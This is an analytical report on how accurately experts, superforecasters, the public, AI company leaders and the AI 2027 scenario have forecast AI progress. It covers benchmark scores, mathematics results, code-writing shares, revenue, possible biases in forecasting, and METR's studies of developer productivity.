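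The jump looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. That was still too low, but on a test this small, solving a few more problems can look like years of progress.

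Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes four times in five. It was one and a half hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result was already above the public's forecast for December and within half an hour of the other two. Todd had predicted about 6 hours by the end of the year, and in October thought that was on track.

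Todd estimates that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But the gap between experts and superforecasters has narrowed since 2022. In late 2025 they usually gave similar forecasts, and when they differed, experts expected more progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on some questions. For example, they expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2037.

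### Famous open problems

The largest errors are in forecasts about mathematics research. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium problems in 2000. OpenAI's AI agents solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median date.

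A second one was solved within three months, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. In between, an OpenAI model had solved several hundred less famous open problems. Five years earlier, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's researchers had celebrated a model that scored 55% on a test of simple word problems, slightly less than a group of children aged nine to twelve.

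People who considered the question closer to the event did only slightly better. In August and September 2025, the LEAP experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. They disagreed widely, with a quarter of them putting the chance by 2030 at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

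LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collects their reasons. People with high forecasts often relied on a remark by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem. They also cited AI's results on FrontierMath and at the Olympiad. People with low forecasts replied that an Olympiad problem can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They also cited the historical rate of one solution in 25 years. That rate was a sensible reference class for human mathematicians, but it provided little evidence about how quickly AI would solve such problems.

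Some of the low numbers reflected the prize rules rather than doubts about AI. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many panellists thought this made 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible. A panellist could therefore have expected a proof in 2026 and still given a low probability. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) counts a solution only if AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. The forecasts for 2027, 2035 and 2054 therefore refer to somewhat different events, but none of the differences is large enough to explain an error of 28 years.

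### One surprise or several?

Many of the forecasts that were too low probably erred for the same reason, so a long list of them is weaker evidence of pessimism bias than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of AI capability and found that progress on three had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. Companies began releasing these models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in 2024. On those three measures, reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast.

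The speed-up surprised people who were following the trend. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last or fall back, so he often forecast something halfway between. That was reasonable, but it made several of his forecasts too low at once. Underestimating FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon for the same reason is arguably a single mistake. But forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had underestimated MATH and MMLU two years before reasoning models appeared, so it was not the only mistake.

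Todd also blames a mistake about how scores rise. He had treated a move from 2% to 4% as a small step, but it was a doubling, and the next doublings would take the score to 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who expects two more percentage points each time will soon be far too low. Scores can't keep doubling all the way to 100%, though, and people who expected a steep climb near the top of SWE-bench forecast too high.

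The record of forecasting surveys may overstate how much people underestimate AI in general, because the surveys lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where questions are easy to settle. The three measures that sped up also consist mostly of these subjects, in which a computer can check answers automatically and so give models endless practice. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, although it had little early data for comparison.

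Scoring forecasts before their deadline further biases the result toward finding them too low. If AI scores 40% on a benchmark in June 2026, a forecast of 30% for the end of the year has already proved too low, but a forecast of 60% can't be proved too high until the year is over. When Todd scored the panel in October, forecasts for the end of 2026 could therefore only be proved too low. Old forecasts of human-level AI have the opposite problem, because so far they can only have been proved too early. Early scoring makes little difference to the FrontierMath result, where AI was already far ahead of the forecasts, and none to the AI Digest survey or the 2022 tournament's benchmark questions, whose dates had passed.

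### Does the error depend on what people forecast?

Revenue forecasts have been even further off than most forecasts of test scores. The AI Digest's readers expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap arose because the organisers had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

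LEAP's superforecasters made a similar error a few months later. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median for leading AI companies was $225 billion, and in October he thought it might be his one forecast that proved too high.

Forecasts of how far AI would spread have had smaller errors. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Some forecasters expect adoption to lag well behind capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one panellist compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expected self-driving vehicles to spread more slowly than the average expert did, because companies must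 deal with new regulations in each city.

Public concern about AI grew less than forecasters expected. The AI Digest's readers predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. About 0.6% did. Some respondents had expected AI to take enough jobs to alarm the public. Epoch AI's writer saw this as an example of technologists' common tendency to overrate the importance of their technology, though he suspected that most people had picked a round number.

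There is much less evidence on how well AI does ordinary work. The forecast for RE-Bench was nearly exact, but the benchmark's problems are well defined and give quick feedback, unlike a real research project with millions of lines of code. Epoch AI warns that a high score does not mean AI can do the research by itself. Lifland and Kokotajlo tried to estimate how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies, and found a smaller gain than *AI 2027* had predicted. Their result depends mostly on a lower estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025, so it reflects the difficulty of measurement as much as it reflects progress.

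Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy have been cautious and, so far, about right. Todd and most of the panel expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he sees none. Longer-range forecasts can't be checked yet. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected big advances in AI by 2030 but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts.

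Correcting an underestimate of AI progress would change those economic forecasts only modestly. Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and even then the economists expected growth of only 3.5%. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, not of how soon such AI would arrive. A forecaster could therefore predict benchmark results accurately and still be badly wrong about growth, or the reverse.

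The same is true of dates for AGI. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition required AI to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the economically useful tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not is closer to the late 2050s, though press reports could easily give it as 2050.

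People who have underestimated AI's test scores may also be giving dates for AGI that are too late, but this doesn't necessarily follow. Epoch AI points to Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Forecasters can hold such a view without expecting scores to rise slowly, if they think high scores reveal little about how close AI is to replacing workers. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-run risks.

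## How accurate have company leaders and scenario writers been?

The boldest short-range forecasts by AI company leaders have mostly been too early. Some came true about a year late, and others have not come true. AI has progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace described in the scenario *AI 2027*. But at least one forecast that a critic dismissed as fantasy was about right.

### Six forecasts with deadlines

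| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, perhaps ten | 2021 or 2026 | False for the whole job |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Elon Musk | 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Had not arrived by early December |
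| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | About a year late at Anthropic |
| Eric Schmidt | July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | July 2026 | About right |
| Julian Schrittwieser | 2025 | Models will work alone for full eight-hour days | Mid-2026 | True if a 50% success rate is enough |

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. By 2021 AI could match specialists at some narrow image-reading tasks, but radiologists also do much other work, and hospitals are still training them in 2026. Hinton later said he had meant only reading scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

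Musk's forecasts are harder to grade because "smarter" has no agreed test. In the yearly collection *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata judged his 2024 forecast mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. His next forecast was more precise because he defined superintelligence as smarter than any human at anything. It has less than a month left and will probably fail. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in 2026 that the company's models still lagged well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue.

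Schmidt, a former head of Google, was more accurate about mathematics than about programming. Todd counts him among the few who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, and notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months after Schmidt's forecast. But Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes his forecast that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year.

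The forecast by Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, was right by one measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours. But in May the best 80% time horizon was about three hours, so anyone who needs a reliable model would call the forecast too early.

For some forecasts, it remains unclear even after the deadline whether they came true. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Meta wanted 65% of engineers in some teams to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026. This target doesn't show how much of their code the engineers actually wrote with AI.

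### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made his forecast on 10 March 2025 while answering a question about jobs. He said that in three to six months the world would reach a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series*). In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and whether a design was secure, at least for a while. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share of it.

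The answer depends heavily on both:

| Whose code | Around the deadline | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | About 90% | |
| All of Anthropic | About 50% | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September 2026 |
| Google | 50% | 75% in April 2026 |
| Several hundred companies | 22% | 52% in spring 2026 |

The first two estimates for autumn 2025 come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which counts lines merged into a shared codebase. Including single-use scripts would bring Anthropic's AI-written share closer to 90% than 50%, which may explain why people inside the company gave such high figures. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) quoted one coder's estimate of 95% just after the deadline. In October Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when his interviewer pressed him, he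 said it held on many teams but not uniformly.

Anthropic's later figures give a better idea of how far off Amodei's forecast was. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic considers the second figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the rest includes code that other software generated automatically. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the company's stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution. If it means roughly the same as merged code, Anthropic reached 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke, eight to twelve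 months after the last date in his range.

Redwood Research's corrected estimate was also slightly too early. In autumn 2025, it expected Amodei's forecast, reasonably interpreted, to come true 9 to 15 months after he made it.

The forecast was much further off for the whole industry. The software company DX asks developers how much of their code AI writes. daily.dev's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* gives their average answer as about 22% at the end of 2025 and 27.4% in early 2026. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports a jump to 51.9% in the second quarter. DX treats these answers as estimates of how much work developers hand to AI, not as counts of code. A JetBrains survey (2026) also suggests that AI's share has not yet reached 90%. About 23% of developers still wrote around three-quarters of their code by hand. If they produced as much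 code per person as everyone else, their handwritten code alone would make up 17% of the total.

The AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). At about the same time as Amodei made his forecast, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, more cautiously predicted that AI would write 95% of code within five years. If the industry reaches that level in 2028, Scott will have been right and Amodei too early.

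How much the miss reveals about Amodei's judgement depends on how confident he was. Redwood Research reads "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, which would imply roughly a 65% chance of the forecast coming true within six months. A well-calibrated forecaster misses about one in three forecasts made with that confidence. The second half of his statement is even harder to call wrong, because he said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code after a year.

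The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much more work people get done. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet when Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Someone could have forecast the 90% correctly and still greatly overestimated the effect on AI research.

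### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains many more checkable numbers than a typical interview. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by estimating a pace for each one. A pace of 1 means that the world moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that level in October, after about six months, so the pace was about a third by this simple calculation.

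Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which the graders considered less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. They therefore combined the results within each category before combining the categories. This gave estimates of progress between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, and they settled on roughly 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

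In July 2026 they added that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The August range isn't directly comparable with the first estimate because the group had dropped its late-2025 predictions about computing power and its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including a SWE-bench score that AI had missed by a wide margin.

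The scenario's individual predictions erred in both directions:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
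| China's distance behind the best models | About 6 months | About 7 months |

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is graded. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical scenario-matching run of the scenario writers' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The forecast of AI's effect on the speed of AI research scored 17%. One of the graders commented on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the scenario writers had lowered their estimate for early 2025.

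The largest error found in the August grading was about public attention, which grew much faster in the scenario than in the chosen survey. In the scenario, China's government also merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that. The group also did not think that Anthropic or OpenAI had become secure against organised criminals and disloyal staff, as the scenario's leading company had. These errors concern how quickly institutions and the public would respond, rather than what AI could do.

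The dates in *AI 2027* are earlier than its writers' median forecasts. In the scenario, AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, but the median forecast of Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, was 2030. Slower progress than in the scenario therefore doesn't by itself show that its writers were too optimistic.

### The authors' changing dates

The authors use the measured pace as one way to update their timelines. In the scenario, AI begins to improve very rapidly at the start of 2027, about 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months, until late 2027. The authors expected it to take somewhat longer because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

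Their forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. These are their medians for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

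*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. New models and a revised version of METR's tests suggested that time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered this to one-year tasks. This second change was a judgement about what an Automated Coder must be able to do, which no benchmark could have settled.

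Two other methods were added in August, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains a simple version of the second. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall median was earlier, partly because the full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development.

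Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods gave similar dates. But the authors chose the inputs and acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple model before choosing his inputs for the full one.

A forecaster who always expects AI too soon has to keep moving the date later. The authors don't fit that pattern, because they moved their dates earlier in April, though this doesn't make their latest dates right. They changed their forecasts again in November. Press coverage could easily give the impression that the dates only move later. Observer described the February grading as delaying AGI to between 2029 and 2032, in an article that cites data from April but doesn't mention that month's shift to earlier dates.

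Kokotajlo and Lifland also agreed more about the near future than their medians suggest. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance by June 2027. They gave a 90% chance by April 2030 and October 2070, respectively. They disagreed mostly about how long an Automated Coder might take if it didn't arrive soon.

### Todd's rule of thumb

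Todd wrote that when AI company leaders expected something in six months, anyone who assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

Amodei's forecast about code fits Todd's rule if he meant Anthropic, which reached 90% within 18 months, but almost certainly not if he meant the industry, where the average was about 52% after 15 months. Even the Anthropic case isn't an independent test, because Todd drew his rule from the same 18 months of progress.

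For longer forecasts, the result depends on whether the rule multiplies the wait or adds to it. If it multiplies the wait by between one and three, Schmidt's forecast about mathematics fits easily, because a wait of 12 months became 14. *AI 2027* also fits, because progress at 70% to 90% of its predicted pace makes each wait 1.1 to 1.4 times as long. Hinton's five-year forecast about radiologists could take up to 15 years and still fit, so it has until 2031, and Musk's first forecast has until at least 2027. If the rule instead adds at most a year, Hinton's forecast has already missed the extended deadline, and Musk's has until the end of 2026.

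Two forecasts will soon provide better tests. In January 2026, Observer reports, Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. Tripling the six months would extend the deadline to July 2027. Anthropic has also forecast AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered very unlikely. Tripling that wait, about two years from 2025, would extend the deadline to about 2031. Tripling allows so much extra time that it is of little use for deciding how far to trust a leader's date.

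### Why lists of failed predictions can't measure bias

Critics often support the charge of optimism with a list of famous failures. Keenable, for example, lists 44 missed predictions made by 30 people from 1950 to 2025, including six by Musk. Such a list can show that people have made bad forecasts, but not how often, because it includes only forecasts that failed. Schmidt's forecast about programmers qualifies for such a list, but his forecast about mathematicians from the same year does not. The list would look the same whether 44 out of 100 forecasts had failed or 44 out of 1,000.

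A list of missed deadlines also leaves out most forecasts that put an advance too late. In 2024 Aidan McLaughlin, a commentator on AI, gave a 60% chance that a model in a particular OpenAI series would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The first solution came about nine months after his deadline. The AI researchers' median date for such a feat was about 2054, which was 28 years too late. Only McLaughlin's error can appear on the list, because the researchers' date is still decades away. One version of Keenable's list has only one entry from the past decade that was too pessimistic, a prediction by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that by 2020 the press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era.

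Including successful forecasts makes a review fairer, but the choice of forecasts can still distort the result. Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated AI, but she warns that people who expect impressive AI are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, avoids some of this by publishing about ten predictions each year and grading all of them the next. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. That gives a failure rate but doesn't measure bias, because the same results would be about what its writers expected if they gave each prediction an even chance, but would show far too much confidence if they were 90% sure of each. And when a forecaster lists only things that will happen within a year, every miss is an event that didn't happen in time, while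 advances that nobody predicted aren't counted as errors.

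## Why might the people who forecast AI lean early?

Forecasters could give dates that are too early even if they never spoke to one another. People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it and to publish a date. Those who use AI may overrate how much it helps them, and some forecasters gain money or attention from bold predictions. The best evidence is for overrated help, which METR measured in an experiment. AI Impacts inferred the size of the selection effect from differences between groups. The effect of incentives on AI forecasts is still mostly conjecture. Other causes push forecasts later, and they seem to have been stronger in most of the recent forecasts of AI test scores.

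### Who joins the field

Suppose that equal numbers of people expect AI in 20, 50 and 80 years, an average of 50. Those who expect it sooner are keener to make a career of it, so the three groups join the field at rates of 3:2:1. Of every six people who join, three expect AI in 20 years, two in 50 and one in 80, an average of 40. People in the field expect AI ten years sooner, on average, than the population they came from, although nobody changed their mind or reasoned badly. If the three groups within the field then publish forecasts at per-person rates of 3:2:1, the published forecasts average about 33 years.

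The field isn't necessarily wrong. If AI actually takes 35 years, the population's average was 15 years too late and the field's only five.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies this argument to real researchers. A person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on unrelated traits, such as general optimism. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, its members will give earlier dates than equally informed outsiders. The effect should be stronger among AGI researchers, who have chosen to work on the most ambitious version of the problem, and weaker where forecasters follow an explicit procedure that others can check.

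In the collection of dated predictions that MIRI began, the median date given since 2000 was 18 years earlier among AGI researchers than among other AI researchers. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. The two groups' earliest forecasts were about five years apart and their latest at least 60 years apart, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. These figures are based on 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers. A colleague of Grace's sorted the forecasters into the two groups quickly, mostly from personal knowledge, and probably already knew some of their dates.

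Grace offers two other explanations for the gap. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own project will take (the planning fallacy), or they may be close enough to the work to see something others have missed. She tried to tell the explanations apart by the pattern each would produce in the data. The planning fallacy might shorten every forecast by the same fraction, while selection would make the AGI group look like the most optimistic part of the wider field. Real expertise might produce a narrower range of dates. The data roughly fit all three patterns.

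AI Impacts reached its estimate of decades by treating the gaps between groups as an upper limit on the bias. It assigned most of each gap to the more optimistic group because that group was smaller. This last step is weak, since a larger group's view isn't more accurate just because more people hold it. In 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still listed the selection of optimistic researchers among the limits of expert surveys, but it cited AI Impacts and added no measurement of its own.

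AI researchers expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems decades later than it did, and the experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated its test scores. This makes it harder to believe that selection has biased researchers' forecasts by decades, because researchers that optimistic should have overestimated what AI would do in the next few years. The selection effect may still exist, but if it does, something else outweighed it in those forecasts.

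In a newer comparison, *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. It summarises the first three surveys of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, from 2025. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. Members of the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts. Selection could explain that gap, but so could expertise, and the public's forecasts have so far been among the least accurate.

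In 2026, the superforecasters, who did not build their reputations on AI, gave a slightly earlier median year for AGI than the experts did. If selection had made the experts' dates decades earlier, the superforecasters should have given dates decades later than the experts did, unless they had borrowed the experts' views. The comparison is weakest for the people whom selection should affect most, because only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the heads of such companies gave much earlier dates than the panel did.

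### Who publishes a date

Most people who have a view about AI never publish it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests several reasons why those who do would give earlier dates than those who don't. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to worry about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print their warning. People also tend to say what they think others don't already believe, though this could favour very late dates as well as very early ones.

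Even a neutral choice of subject can leave late forecasts unpublished. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five may have no reason to. If they don't, a reader who collects the dates will find only forecasts for the first half of the century.

People who compile forecasts have made a similar mistake. Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and MIRI's collection counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. It also included several 70-year forecasts from a group apparently offered the choices "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", but left out the people who chose the other two answers. Such cases made the collection look more optimistic than the forecasters were, and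 AI Impacts tried to remove them.

AI Impacts found that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do, though this finding is rough. Survey answers are usually anonymous, so they bring little fame or money. If a desire for attention were making public forecasts decades too early, the gap between statements and surveys should have been larger.

### Judging AI by using it

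*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study at METR, tested how well people who work with AI every day can judge its usefulness. Its 16 programmers had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For almost every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI.

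When AI was allowed, the programmers could choose any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour. To measure the effect of AI, METR adjusted for task difficulty, divided the average time with AI allowed by the average time without AI, and subtracted one. A negative result means AI saved time.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
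|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | −38% |
| The programmers, before each task | −24% |
| The programmers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers forecast that a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 76 with it. After the study they believed such tasks had taken about 80 minutes, but the measured figure was 119. The 95% range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been very small, but even 2% is far from what anyone expected. The economists and machine-learning experts made less accurate forecasts than the programmers, although METR offered to pay them for accuracy.

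The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The first four were that the programmers knew their code very well, the projects were large, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The fifth was overoptimism about AI. The programmers were free to work without it, and presumably would have done so more often if they had known it was slowing them down.

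Nobody has established why the programmers still thought AI had saved them time. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study didn't fully explain this. Some programmers found that work took less effort with AI, and perhaps easier work feels faster.

The tasks may have been unusually hard to speed up. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. That could explain part of the slowdown, but not the gap between the programmers' forecasts and METR's measurements, because both covered the same tasks.

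### The follow-up, and what people report now

The slowdown probably no longer holds. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools, covering 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first experiment, METR estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18%, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, it estimated a reduction of 4%, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

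METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they wanted to use AI for. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

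*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to allow for the missing people and tasks. Using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, it calculates a speedup of about 20%. The paper presents this as a way to explore the problem, not as a best guess.

People report much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can rise more than value because people can save a great deal of time on tasks they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI, such as building an interactive chart that adds little to their project.

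METR gives several reasons to be cautious about its survey results. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first experiment. METR raised similar doubts about a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report.

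Self-reports of how much time AI saves can be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. Working three times as fast means taking about 67% less time. If people who report that speedup today overestimate the saving by 39 percentage points, as the programmers did in 2025, the true saving is 28% and they work about 1.4 times as fast. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, because the experiment used older tools and a small, unusual group of people.

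Part of the gain may also disappear after the programmer has finished. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of more than 100,000 programmers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. AI agents that worked alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but that with AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. Programmers notice how quickly the code appears, but much of the delay falls on the people who check it.

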